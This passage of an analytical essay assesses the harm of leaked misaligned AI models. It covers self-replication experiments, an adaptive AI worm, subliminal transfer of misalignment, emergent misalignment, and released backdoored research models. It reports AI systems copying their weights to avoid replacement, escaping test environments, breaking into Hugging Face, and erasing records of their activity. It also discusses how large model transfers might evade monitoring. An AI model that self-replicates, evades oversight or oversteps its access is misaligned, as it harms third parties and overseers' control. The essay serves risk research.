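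Such attacks seem to be rare among public models. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model pages on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, about one in 650,000. People had downloaded them 2,428 times in total. The main campaign used weights files to hide a program for controlling Windows computers, and another aimed to hijack coding agents.

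The harm in these cases doesn't depend on whether the model is aligned. A thief could attach the same code to an honest model, or to no model at all, as in the fake Qwen2. A scanner can look for code where there should only be numbers, but that won't detect misalignment, because a misaligned model's weights are also just numbers and can be stored in a valid safetensors file.

An attacker who used malicious code to take control of someone's GPU could install and start a misaligned model there without the owner knowing. The attacker would still have knowingly chosen to run it.

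### When a trait passes to another model

A misaligned model might also affect models that don't contain its weights. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which one model picks up a trait from another through data that seems unrelated to that trait.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) largely followed the procedure of the original experiment. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They fine-tuned a "student" on 10,000 of the answers that contained only numbers. The student's training data did not include the instruction about the animal. They then asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was. When the animal was the wolf, the model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, it mentioned them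 in up to 50.4% of answers when both the training examples and the questions opened with Qwen's default instructions, and in up to 97.9% when both opened with a version that named ChatGPT instead.

The usual explanation depends on the two models having started from the same weights. If training moved the teacher slightly away from those weights, a student that learns to imitate the teacher's numbers will tend to move in the same direction and so pick up the teacher's liking for wolves.

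Misalignment can spread in the same way. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) made teacher models misaligned by fine-tuning them on narrow sets of harmful answers. Student models that began as copies of the same original model then learned from these teachers on harmless prompts and became misaligned too, even when the students wrote all the text and the teacher only scored it. Fine-tuning on good answers of almost any kind largely reversed the effect, which helps if someone knows the model is misaligned.

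Researchers still disagree about how much the effect depends on a shared starting model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested many combinations of very small models and found that the effect did not require a shared starting point but was usually tiny without one. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than every untreated comparison student, and the median rise among them was 35 percentage points. When the two differed in both starting weights and the order of their training data, the figures were 19% and 0.8 points.

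Most other results also show no transfer between model families. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that animal preferences did not transfer between Qwen and OLMo models in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) found that skill at counting letters passed from one copy of a Qwen model to another through unrelated text, but not to a model from a different family. However, *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes later work in which even hidden triggers passed between families.

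The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it mostly vanished when they questioned the student under different opening instructions from those used in training, and disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of a small add-on. Tang and colleagues, however, did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a model with 160 million parameters.

A leaked research model might well meet the shared-model condition, because researchers often build on popular open models that thousands of other people also fine-tune. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) gives the example of a politically biased model that a company uses to generate code or mathematical reasoning for training its successors, which inherit the bias. A fake Qwen could pass on its misalignment in the same way, and deleting the fake would not repair the students. The people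 who ran those students would be fully unaware operators, since the students' names and publishers would be genuine. But someone has to run the teacher before it can generate any training material.

### What an unaware operator still provides

The routes that could start a model need someone's machine to already have enough memory and matching inference code. Accidents are therefore most likely with small models. Many people have a graphics card that can hold a compressed 27-billion-parameter model, and they might run a fake one without checking it. A company that pays for the hardware to run a trillion-parameter model usually has someone who checks what it is running.

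The contrast between leaked weights and an escaped virus is weaker when the operator doesn't know what they are running. A person who starts a sleeper agent distributed under a trusted name hasn't chosen the danger, just as a laboratory worker who unknowingly carries a virus home hasn't. Warnings and criminal penalties don't deter people who think they are doing something ordinary, so protection has to come from checking that a model is the one it is labeled as. Each mistake still starts only one copy, and another copy needs another download or another mistake, unless the running model can set up the next one itself.

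## How far a running copy could spread without its operator

Whether a running model spreads beyond its operator's machine depends on whether it can copy itself (capability) and whether it tries to (propensity). In nearly all the experiments, researchers told a model to spread and recorded how far it got, which measures capability. Evidence about models that nobody told to spread comes from a few laboratory tests and some real incidents.

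### Copying from server to server

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, published the clearest test of whether a model can copy itself to another machine in May 2026. Air and colleagues put an agent on one GPU server and gave it access to a second server on an isolated network. The second server ran a web application with a weakness the researchers had planted. The agent's instructions named this server as the target and told the agent to break in and install a full working copy of the model. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered a request.

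Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 16 of the 48 runs in which it did not refuse, or 33%. The much larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 9 of 47, or 19%. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B succeeded in 13% of runs, while the previous model of the same size did not succeed in any of its 25 runs, although it took full control of the target in nine.

Breaking in was often easier than copying the model. The 122-billion-parameter model got full control of the target in 30 runs but left a working copy in only nine. Air and colleagues attributed most failures at the copying stage to transfers that timed out and agents that ran out of room for text, which better harnesses might fix. They cite a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues in which an older Qwen model with 32 billion parameters had direct access to the target and copied itself in 70% of attempts.

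Claude and GPT models took the same test, but they tried to install Qwen3.5-122B-A10B because they could not copy their own weights, which stay on their makers' servers. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of the runs it did not refuse, compared with 6% for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had released nine months earlier. GPT-5.4 reached 33%, and GPT-5 never succeeded. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes an outside expert, Casanova-Mazet, who thought this rate of improvement was the new part of the result. The 81% is not a rate of self-replication, because Claude installed Qwen rather than a copy of itself. Qwen would then have to carry out the next break-in, and it succeeds far less often.

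The researchers also tested whether copies could make further copies. With the 122-billion-parameter model, the success rate was 9% at the second target and 6% at the third. Each target had a different weakness, so the decline doesn't show that the copies were getting worse.

For a separate demonstration, the researchers rented four machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the Canadian machine with one prompt and did not intervene again. It installed a copy of itself on the American machine, that copy installed another in Finland, and the Finnish copy installed one in India. The chain took 2 hours 41 minutes, and the last copy was ready to continue when the researchers stopped the experiment. This proves that such a chain can happen, but one success is not enough to estimate how often it would.

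These targets were much easier than most real ones. They had no web application firewalls, no intrusion detection and no limit on repeated attempts, and each stored login details where real applications rarely keep them. The researchers also made sure that every target had a large enough GPU and that the agent knew where to find it. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside a laboratory would probably be finding GPU servers that an agent could reach and break into.

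### A worm that had to find its own targets

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested some of that searching. They built an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. They released a worm from one machine, gave it no information about the others and let it run for seven days without intervening.

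They did this 15 times. On average the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took full control of 23.1 machines and installed itself on 20.4 of them. The longest line of descent ran to seven generations, and the average was about five. (The paper also puts the share of the network that the worm exploited at 73.8%, but that figure matches 23.1 out of the 31.3 weaknesses found. As a share of 33 machines it would be 70%.)

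Growing from one machine to about 21 in a week takes a little over four doublings, or one every 1.6 days on average. The early doublings were probably quicker, because the worm had fewer machines left to infect as the week went on.

Most of those 20.4 machines did not need to run the model. The worm consisted of a harness and an open-weight model, which needed a GPU as large as an A100. The worm installed both on machines with a suitable GPU. On other machines it installed only the harness, which sent prompts to a model running elsewhere. At the start of each run, the researchers supplied the model from GPU machines outside the network, which represented earlier victims.

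A shortage of GPUs therefore limits how many copies can run more than how far each copy can reach. One copy on one good GPU could direct attacks from dozens of cheap devices. Defenders who found that GPU could cut all those devices off from the model, unless the harness could switch to another GPU, as this worm's could.

The model also depended heavily on its harness. A model small enough for one GPU tends to forget what it has learned and repeat attacks that have already failed. Guan and colleagues compensated with a harness that split the job into stages, kept organised notes and supplied technical information when the model needed it. They have not published the harness, so anyone with leaked weights would have to build something similar, which takes far more skill than starting a chat server.

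Traditional worms carry a fixed list of software flaws, so people can stop them by patching those flaws. This worm read public security notices as it spread, and it exploited three flaws that became public after the model's training ended. Several times it rewrote its own code after an attempt failed, although nobody had told it to improve itself. For that reason, the researchers put all containment outside the machines the worm could control.

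Every machine on the network had at least one planted weakness, and none ran software that actively fights intruders. Guan and colleagues call this density of weak machines artificial and acknowledge that the experiment did not test whether the worm could find rare targets or avoid monitoring. They also left out features that would have helped the worm hide or resist removal. Individual attacks often failed, but many copies could keep trying over the course of a week.

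### Cheap household devices

Unlike GPU servers, cheap smart devices are plentiful and often have nobody looking after them. In October 2026, Zhou and Freeman, two researchers at Anthropic, reported several experiments on whether small models could spread across these devices.

*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes splitting a version of Google's Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters among 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, bought for about $55 each, because no single box had enough memory. The model ran at 0.39 tokens a second, or about 43 minutes for 1,000 tokens. If an agent had to write 100,000 tokens to set up its next copy, which is only a guess, it would need about three days at that speed.

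This part showed that very cheap hardware can run a fairly capable model, but the researchers set up the TV boxes themselves, so it left open whether a model could install itself there. In a separate test of installation on unfamiliar hardware, a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of machine.

They then tested spreading on eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four out of five trials. In the remaining trial it reached seven, according to *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The same article says that GLM-5.2 was installing a different model, with 8 billion parameters, so a stronger model was again spreading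 a weaker one, as with Claude and Qwen.

Small models could do many of the steps separately but could not complete the whole sequence. The test was also easier than real life. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps, and Saxton explains that the devices accepted connections without a password. Zhou and Freeman treated the results as an upper bound and wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

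When small models left notes for later copies, success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. This smaller finding may matter more over time because notes are an easy way for otherwise identical copies to differ and improve, which the evolutionary argument about rogue AIs requires.

Zhou and Freeman measured how quickly small models had been improving and projected that models of up to 30 billion parameters would match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They thought small models that carry their own weights from device to device might be possible soon afterwards, and they expected the number of infected devices to double every few days. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes their advice to make systems harder to infect and to prepare for a world where replicators "are here to stay".

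Doubling every few days is slow for a computer worm but very fast by most other standards. If nothing slowed the spread, an infection that doubled every three days would grow from one device to about a thousand in a month and two million in nine weeks.

Two million insecure devices is a realistic number, since an existing criminal network called Kimwolf infected more than that at its peak, mostly TV boxes and cheap routers. 华尔街见闻 reports that the Anthropic researchers estimate a network of two million devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model at once, using 15 devices per copy. Together, the copies would produce about as much text as 40 H100s.

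Renting forty H100s would cost roughly $110 an hour at the recent price of $2.74 each. Anyone who just wanted computing power would be better off renting it, so the network of TV boxes would be attractive only because nobody could switch it off. The estimate is also generous because the test boxes shared one local network. Few homes have 15 TV boxes, so real groups would have to pass data between houses over the internet for every token.

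A model that fits on a single cheap device avoids this problem but is much less capable. Saxton put a 1-billion-parameter model on the small computer that controls his lights and gave it a list of three devices. It followed his rules and then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

### How many targets a copy needs

These success rates make it possible to work out roughly what it would take for a model to keep spreading. The number of copies grows only if each copy makes more than one other on average, which means a reproduction number above 1. For a model that breaks into servers,

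*R* = *m* × *s*

where *m* is the number of suitable targets that a copy attacks before someone removes it, and *s* is the chance that an attack leaves a working copy behind. A suitable target here is one like those in the tests, with a big enough GPU and a weakness that the model can exploit. *R* passes 1 when *m* is greater than 1/*s*.

| Result from Air and colleagues | Success rate | Targets needed for *R* = 1 |
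|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, first target | 33% | 3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, first target | 19% | about 5 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, second target | 9% | about 11 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, third target | 6% | about 17 |
| The same, counting refusals as failures | 1.4% | about 70 |

At a 33% success rate, a copy needs more than three suitable targets before removal, and at 6% it needs about seventeen.

The higher success rates somewhat overstate the ability to reproduce, because a run counted as a success once the new copy answered a request. To reproduce, the copy also has to start attacking something. In one version of the test, Air and colleagues required the agent to launch its successor itself, and the 122-billion-parameter model did so in 2 of 32 runs, also about 6%. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 1.7% and 20%, so the threshold could be between five and nearly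 sixty targets.

Refusals also make a big difference. At the third target, the model refused in 327 of 421 runs. An ordinary model would therefore sometimes stop the spread by refusing, which a model without refusals would not do.

Time seems unlikely to limit *m*. A successful replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. A copy that survived for ten days could make 240 to 480 attempts if each took as long as a successful one. Even if defenders removed every copy after two hours, each would have time for two to four attempts. At a 33% success rate, that puts *R* between 0.67 and 1.33.

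Nobody has measured what share of reachable machines are suitable targets. If it were one in 10,000, a copy would have to examine about 30,000 machines to find three, and the search might give it away. The supply of targets also shrinks as copies spread and owners fix their machines, so *R* can start above 1 and fall below it. The experiments measured *s* fairly well for easy targets, but *m* on the real internet is almost unknown.

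### File sizes, traffic and monitoring

Sceptics doubt that a copy would get many chances to spread, partly because transferring a large model is conspicuous. Traditional worms are usually a few megabytes at most. The 16-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B is 54 GB, which takes about seven minutes to send at one gigabit per second and 72 minutes at 100 megabits per second. The 119 GB copy of the larger model would take 16 minutes and more than two and a half hours, respectively. If an alarm for unusual traffic is installed, a server that suddenly sends that much data to an unfamiliar address should set it off.

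The running copy is also hard to miss. Qwen3.6-27B and its working memory can fill most of an 80 GB GPU, so the owner's programs might slow down or crash. The GPU would be busy at odd hours, and a new server process would appear in the list of running programs.

Air and colleagues agree that these signals make detection possible in principle but give reasons why it may fail in practice. Companies that work with AI routinely move huge model files and run similar servers. The agents also transferred the files in several ways and set up each copy differently, so defenders would have no single pattern to look for.

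The agents that downloaded weights from Hugging Face would have looked like ordinary developers to a network monitor. A leaked private model could not spread this way unless somebody posted it on a public site, and the site's staff could then delete it. Compression would help a leaked model more by making it faster to send. The four-bit version of Qwen3.6-27B is around 22 GB, which takes about three minutes to send at one gigabit per second.

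Monitoring therefore protects a well-run data centre much better than a TV box. Fast hardware usually has an owner who would notice a running copy, and hardware that nobody watches is usually slow. A replicator would do best on forgotten GPU servers, but nobody has counted how many of those exist.

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system and runs the software company CIQ, objected to the device experiments more bluntly. He pointed out that the Anthropic researchers had used their own software to launch the agents, told the agents to spread and left the targets open. In a post that Nolan quotes, he wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and had still not demonstrated what its headline suggested.

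Kurtzer is right that no small model has carried itself from one household device to the next without help. His complaint about open targets is also fair, although Guan and colleagues did make their worm find the weaknesses it exploited. The complaint that researchers told the agents to spread is a good answer to the fear that an AI will escape by its own choice, but it doesn't address the risk that someone will launch a worm deliberately, because that person will also tell it to spread.

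### Whether models try without being told

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, looked for unprompted attempts at replication in its evaluations and had seen none by late 2025, Air and colleagues report. But the models' success rate on replication tasks had risen from 5% to 60% in two years. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that a model that succeeded at every separate task might still be unable to complete the whole process.

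Not seeing an attempt is reassuring only for the situations that the institute tested, and other researchers have found attempts under particular conditions. Air and colleagues list three examples:

- *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) found that more than half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a cluster of computers and were under pressure to keep a service running.
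- In 2024 Meinke and colleagues found that leading models sometimes tried to copy their weights to another server after learning that someone was about to replace them.
- Also in 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned Claude 3 Opus on documents which said that its maker would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When it had a chance to copy its weights elsewhere, it did so in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training.

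In each case, the researchers built a situation in which copying was possible and useful to the model. The results are therefore poor estimates of how often an ordinary agent would copy itself, but they show that a model can be inclined to do so without being instructed to.

Agents have also acquired resources without permission. Live Science mentions a December 2025 study in which researchers linked to the Chinese company Alibaba said an experimental agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency. A replicating model would need computing power and money, although this agent is not known to have copied itself.

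### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most serious known case of undirected harm came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, on a set of hacking problems called ExploitGym. OpenAI had intentionally reduced the models' safeguards for the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The models correctly worked out that Hugging Face had the solutions. They then escaped from the closed test environment, broke into Hugging Face's systems and took the solutions from its database.

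Nobody had asked the models to do any of this. OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on a narrow goal, and nothing in the account suggests that they were trying to harm Hugging Face or escape from OpenAI permanently. Kahn and Forlini report that the same prototype also broke out of closed environments during other tests, but did not attack another company in those cases.

Hugging Face had already found and contained the attack when OpenAI got in touch. Its staff had first tried using an American model for their defense, but the model's safeguards kept getting in the way, so they used an open-weight model from Z.ai. OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that it brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings. The research groups METR and Redwood Research assessed how the models had behaved.

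This case is strong evidence that a model can attack outsiders when nobody wants it to. It is much weaker evidence about replication, since the models stole test answers but did not copy themselves. They did not need to, because they could reach Hugging Face from OpenAI's own machines. A running model can therefore do harm well beyond its operator's machines without copying itself.

OpenAI was also running both models the whole time. It supplied the hardware, the prompt and the harness, and could stop either model. In an update a week later, OpenAI (2026) said it had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access to it. That was enough because, as far as anyone knows, the weights had never left the company. If a stranger had been running a leaked copy, OpenAI could not have stopped it, and the stranger might not have noticed the attack or cared about it.

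In the autumn, the research group Transluce reported further attacks by OpenAI agents, on targets including Australian government sites and the University of New Mexico, and said the agents might still have been active in September (Nolan, 2026, *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*). A week later, the security company Asymmetric Security said the agents had taken data, most of it public, from 55 websites between March and September. The agents had also tried to create accounts, and some had apparently tried to erase records of what they had done (Smalley, 2026, *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*).

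These reports are about break-ins and data collection, so they do not overturn the UK institute's finding on replication, but they do make it less reassuring. An agent that opens accounts and hides its activity to finish a task is already doing part of what a model would have to do to keep running without an operator. If copying itself also helped with the task, it is hard to be confident that such an agent would not do it.

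### What deliberate misalignment might add

In the four-country chain, the model spread because it was following its prompt. Each copy had to pass the prompt on, and a copy that arrived without it would have sat idle. A model trained to replicate would carry the tendency in its weights, so every copy would have it. It might begin to spread when its operator had asked only for a summary of some documents, if the harness gave it a command line and a network connection.

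The Claude 3 Opus result suggests that such training is possible. Greenblatt and colleagues gave the model documents that supplied a reason to copy itself, without training it to do so, and the rate at which it tried rose from almost zero to at least a third. A research group that wanted to study resistance to shutdown or retraining might well build a model with a similar tendency, and leaking it would be much worse than leaking one that gives bad financial advice.

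How much worse it would be depends on how reliably the tendency appears. Suppose that a leaked model tries to spread in one run out of twenty and succeeds against a third of its targets. If each new copy also had a one-in-twenty chance of trying, a copy would need access to about 60 suitable targets, rather than three, for *R* to reach 1. But a copy that tries would probably pass its notes and prompt to the next, much as the small models in the Anthropic tests did. Nearly all of its descendants would then try to spread too, even though the first attempt was rare.

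Most deliberately misaligned models have no tendency to spread, because researchers usually train them to show one particular failure. For example, a team testing whether safety training removes a hidden trigger needs a model with a trigger. Training the model to spread as well would add a risk to manage without helping the test. Many of these models are also too weak to break into other systems.

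It is harder to predict whether a model that schemes towards some other goal would copy itself. More copies would make it harder to shut down, which helps with almost any goal. However, sending 54 GB to a stranger's server could easily be detected, and a model that is good at hiding might prefer to behave well on the machine it already has. Nobody has published a test of what a capable scheming model does with a command line, an open network and no instruction to replicate, and such a test would be dangerous if run carelessly.

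A model's trained tendency to spread matters most when its operator doesn't want it to spread, as with a curious hobbyist or someone who downloaded it under a false name. An operator who wants a worm can use the prompt to tell the model to spread. Qwen3.6-27B, which anyone can download, followed that instruction in a third of the runs it did not refuse.

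## How much harm a leak would add to what is already possible

A leak matters only if it lets someone do harm that they couldn't have done with a model they can already download. So the harm that follows a leak has to be compared with the harm the same people would have done anyway:

added harm = (*s* × *k* × *D*) − *B*

Here *s* is the chance that someone starts the leaked model, *k* is the chance that it then keeps running long enough to do damage, and *D* is the damage if it does. *B* is the harm the same people would have done, on average, without the leak.

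Here is an example with invented numbers. There is a 50% chance that someone starts the leaked model, a 20% chance that it then keeps running, and $10 million of damage if it does. The expected harm is 0.5 × 0.2 × $10 million, or $1 million. If the same people would have done $900,000 of harm with a free model, the leak adds $100,000. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Expected harm from the leaked model | Harm anyway | Added harm |
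|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $1 million | $0.9 million | $0.1 million |
| Someone is certain to start it | $2 million | $1.8 million | $0.2 million |
| It is certain to keep running | $5 million | $0.9 million | $4.1 million |
| The damage is $1 billion | $100 million | $0.9 million | $99.1 million |
| The same people would otherwise have done no harm | $1 million | nothing | $1 million |

(In the second row the harm anyway doubles too, because the extra people who start the leaked model would also have used a free one. The third row assumes that the leaked model is harder to stop than a free one.)

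Damage affects the result most because it can range from one person's savings to billions of dollars, while a probability can't go above 1. The harm people would have done anyway (*B*) also matters a great deal when the leaked model is about as capable as the free ones, because the added harm is then a small difference between two larger numbers. In the example, a rise of about 11% in *B* would reduce the added harm to zero.

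The added harm can even be negative. If a scheming model cheated its criminal operator and did only $5 million of damage, the expected harm would fall to $500,000, which is $400,000 less than if the criminal had used an obedient model.

*B* also depends on who the operator is. It is large for a criminal, who would have used something else to do harm, and close to zero for a curious hobbyist or someone who downloaded a copy posted under a trusted name, because neither was going to harm anyone. A leak can therefore add more harm through an accident than through a crime that does the same damage.

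### How easily anyone can make a misaligned model

People who want a misaligned model can make one without waiting for a leak. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security weakness and no warning about it. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and used an ordinary GPT-4o to score the answers for harm.

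The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, and the original never did. Its answers included the claim that AIs should enslave humans and, for a user who was fed up with their husband, the suggestion of a hitman. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer model, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

The effect did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the user in the training data had asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect depends on the apparent intention behind the answers.

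Such a model would be less useful to criminals than its answers suggest, because it usually still refused openly harmful requests. Models fine-tuned to stop refusing complied with such requests but did not become broadly misaligned. The researchers also warn that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) wanted small models that showed the effect clearly. The best open-weight example at the time, a fine-tuned Qwen coding model, gave misaligned answers only 6% of the time and incoherent ones 33% of the time. They instead fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. All nine models they tried, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, became misaligned. The best gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time and were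 coherent in 99% of their answers.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no extra data | 0% |
| GPT-4o | insecure code | about 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | insecure code | about 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | insecure code | 6% |
| Qwen, 32 billion parameters | harmful advice | 18–39% |
| Qwen, 14 billion parameters, all weights trained | harmful advice | up to 36% |
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | harmful advice | up to 9% |

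A very small change to the weights was enough. In one experiment, Turner and colleagues altered a single block of weights *W* in one of a model's 48 layers:

*W*<sub>new</sub> = *W* + *ba*<sup>T</sup>

where *a* and *b* are each just one list of numbers. The model, with 14 billion parameters, then gave misaligned answers 9.5% to 21.5% of the time, depending on the training data. Anyone with the original model could apply this change from a file small enough to email.

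### Whether the headline rates are too high

The 20% figure for GPT-4o depends on which questions were asked. Schreiber and Goldstein point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) that the original researchers picked the eight questions afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour. On 48 questions chosen in advance, the rate was 6%. A reader of Turner and colleagues' post commented that this was close to the rate for a GPT-4o that had only been fine-tuned to stop refusing.

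Schreiber and Goldstein ran a broader test with 240 unfinished sentences, such as one about what the speaker would do to someone who had betrayed them. They confirmed the effect in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open-weight models became misaligned in both training runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. The misalignment also tended to appear late, after the model had mostly learned to write insecure code. Stopping the training early prevented it and kept 93% of the coding skill on average. A company can use early stopping to avoid misalignment, but it doesn't hinder someone who wants a misaligned model, because they can keep training.

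These results conflict less with the small misaligned models than they seem to, because Schreiber and Goldstein's main test used insecure code, and training on harmful advice seems to be better at causing misalignment. The same reader thought this weakened the claim of *broad* misalignment, since bad medical advice and bad relationship advice are both advice. The researchers answered that there is a large difference between recommending the wrong vitamin and recommending the murder of a husband.

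Rates are also high on questions other than the eight, at least for models trained on bad advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates of 27% to 35% on 168 prompts about subjects outside the training data.

It is less clear how long the misalignment lasts. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to remove it almost at once, but this effect depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make a model misaligned, repair it and make it misaligned again. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) adds that any single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the cut-off score and the prompts, and that models with similar rates can behave very differently.

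The criticism is a good reason to distrust any one percentage. It is much weaker evidence that misaligned models are hard to make, because people can train the bad behaviour directly instead of relying on a side effect of training on insecure code.

### Misaligned models that anyone can download

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made and released 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and smaller versions based on a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters. The behaviours include a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and a secret goal of making the user emotionally attached. Some are closer to jokes, such as increasingly defensive replies about the dignity of inanimate objects.

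To plant a behaviour, the researchers fine-tuned the model either on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the model not to confess. The public release includes the training data and the program that makes the models, so people can also use it to make new ones.

The paper's main text gives scientific reasons for releasing the models but does not discuss the risks of releasing them. Earlier work had provided only a handful of models with hidden behaviour, too few to tell which methods of finding it work in general.

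Turner and colleagues also published their models, code and training data. A reader objected that the training data was online as plain text, so programs that collect text from the web might pick it up by accident and another developer might then train a model on it. The researchers agreed that harm was unlikely "but that the risk is there", and they compressed the files. They later encrypted them and put the password in the instructions, where a person would find it but a simple program wouldn't. This protects other models from the data, but people can still run the misaligned models, which are meant for anyone to download.

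If one of these models did hurt someone, the harm would be as hard to trace as any that GPT-4chan caused.

### A small model built on public weights

Suppose a research group fine-tunes Qwen3.6-27B to give dangerous advice and the weights leak. Someone who wanted such a model could already have downloaded a similar one, or made one by fine-tuning on a few thousand examples. For that person, *B* is about as large as the expected harm from the leaked model, so the leak adds almost no harm.

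A leak could add harm in two ways. The group might have trained a behaviour that no public model has, such as a strong tendency to copy itself, and a thief would not have to do that training. Or the model might reach people who don't know what it is. Those people would otherwise have run the ordinary Qwen, so any harm the misalignment does to them is new. But this danger doesn't depend much on the leak, because a saboteur could already release one of the AuditBench models under a false name.

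A leak of this kind would probably embarrass the laboratory more than it endangered the public.

### A misaligned version of an unreleased model

A leak could add more harm if researchers start from a model that their company hasn't released, because a thief would get abilities that no downloadable model has. A thief with a specific use in mind would find the trained misalignment mostly a nuisance and would try to train it away.

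For misuse, leaking a model that the company had trained to obey would be worse than leaking a misaligned one. Sheshadri and colleagues used one such obedient model, a "helpful-only" Claude without the usual refusals, to write the conversations for AuditBench. A laboratory would be wrong to guard its misaligned models more closely than its obedient ones.

How much harm a leak adds depends on how soon open-weight models catch up with the stolen model. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that a closed model had reached the same score 93 days earlier. In May, the research group Epoch AI had estimated that the gap had averaged four months since January.

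Open-weight models are further behind in hacking, which matters more here. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives Epoch AI's figure for October as six to seven months. UK AISI measured a gap of four to seven months for a model released in June, down from six to ten months for earlier ones.

All of these figures compare open-weight models with closed models that the public can use. Companies also have stronger models they haven't released, so a stolen model could be further ahead of open-weight models than these figures suggest. If a thief took a model three months before its planned release, and open-weight models stayed three months behind released closed models, the thief would have a lead of about six months.

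As free models improve, *B* rises and the leak adds less each month. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, gives an idea of the size of this effect. In one test it wrote working attacks on a set of weaknesses in the Firefox browser 181 times, whereas the company's previous model had managed two in several hundred attempts. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders of computer systems. By September there was a free model with comparable skills, GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, according to Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts with simple techniques. (They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but Epoch AI also ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model for hacking.)

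If the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April, the thieves would have had an ability that no downloadable model had for about five months. The same leak in November would have added much less. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) showed that by then GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

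Five months is long enough to do serious damage, and the damage would remain after free models caught up.

### What a bad computer worm could cost

The nearest precedent for leaked AI abilities of this kind is a leak of NSA hacking tools, which a group called the Shadow Brokers published in April 2017. Within two months, other attackers had used the tools in two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya. An accidental off switch stopped WannaCry after seven hours. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), estimate that WannaCry did about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. They think a worst-case version of either could have cost around $100 billion.

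A worm this destructive needs an "elite exploit", an attack on widely used software that takes control of a machine without its user clicking on anything. Most criminals can't launch such a worm because elite exploits are much harder to make than the rest of it.

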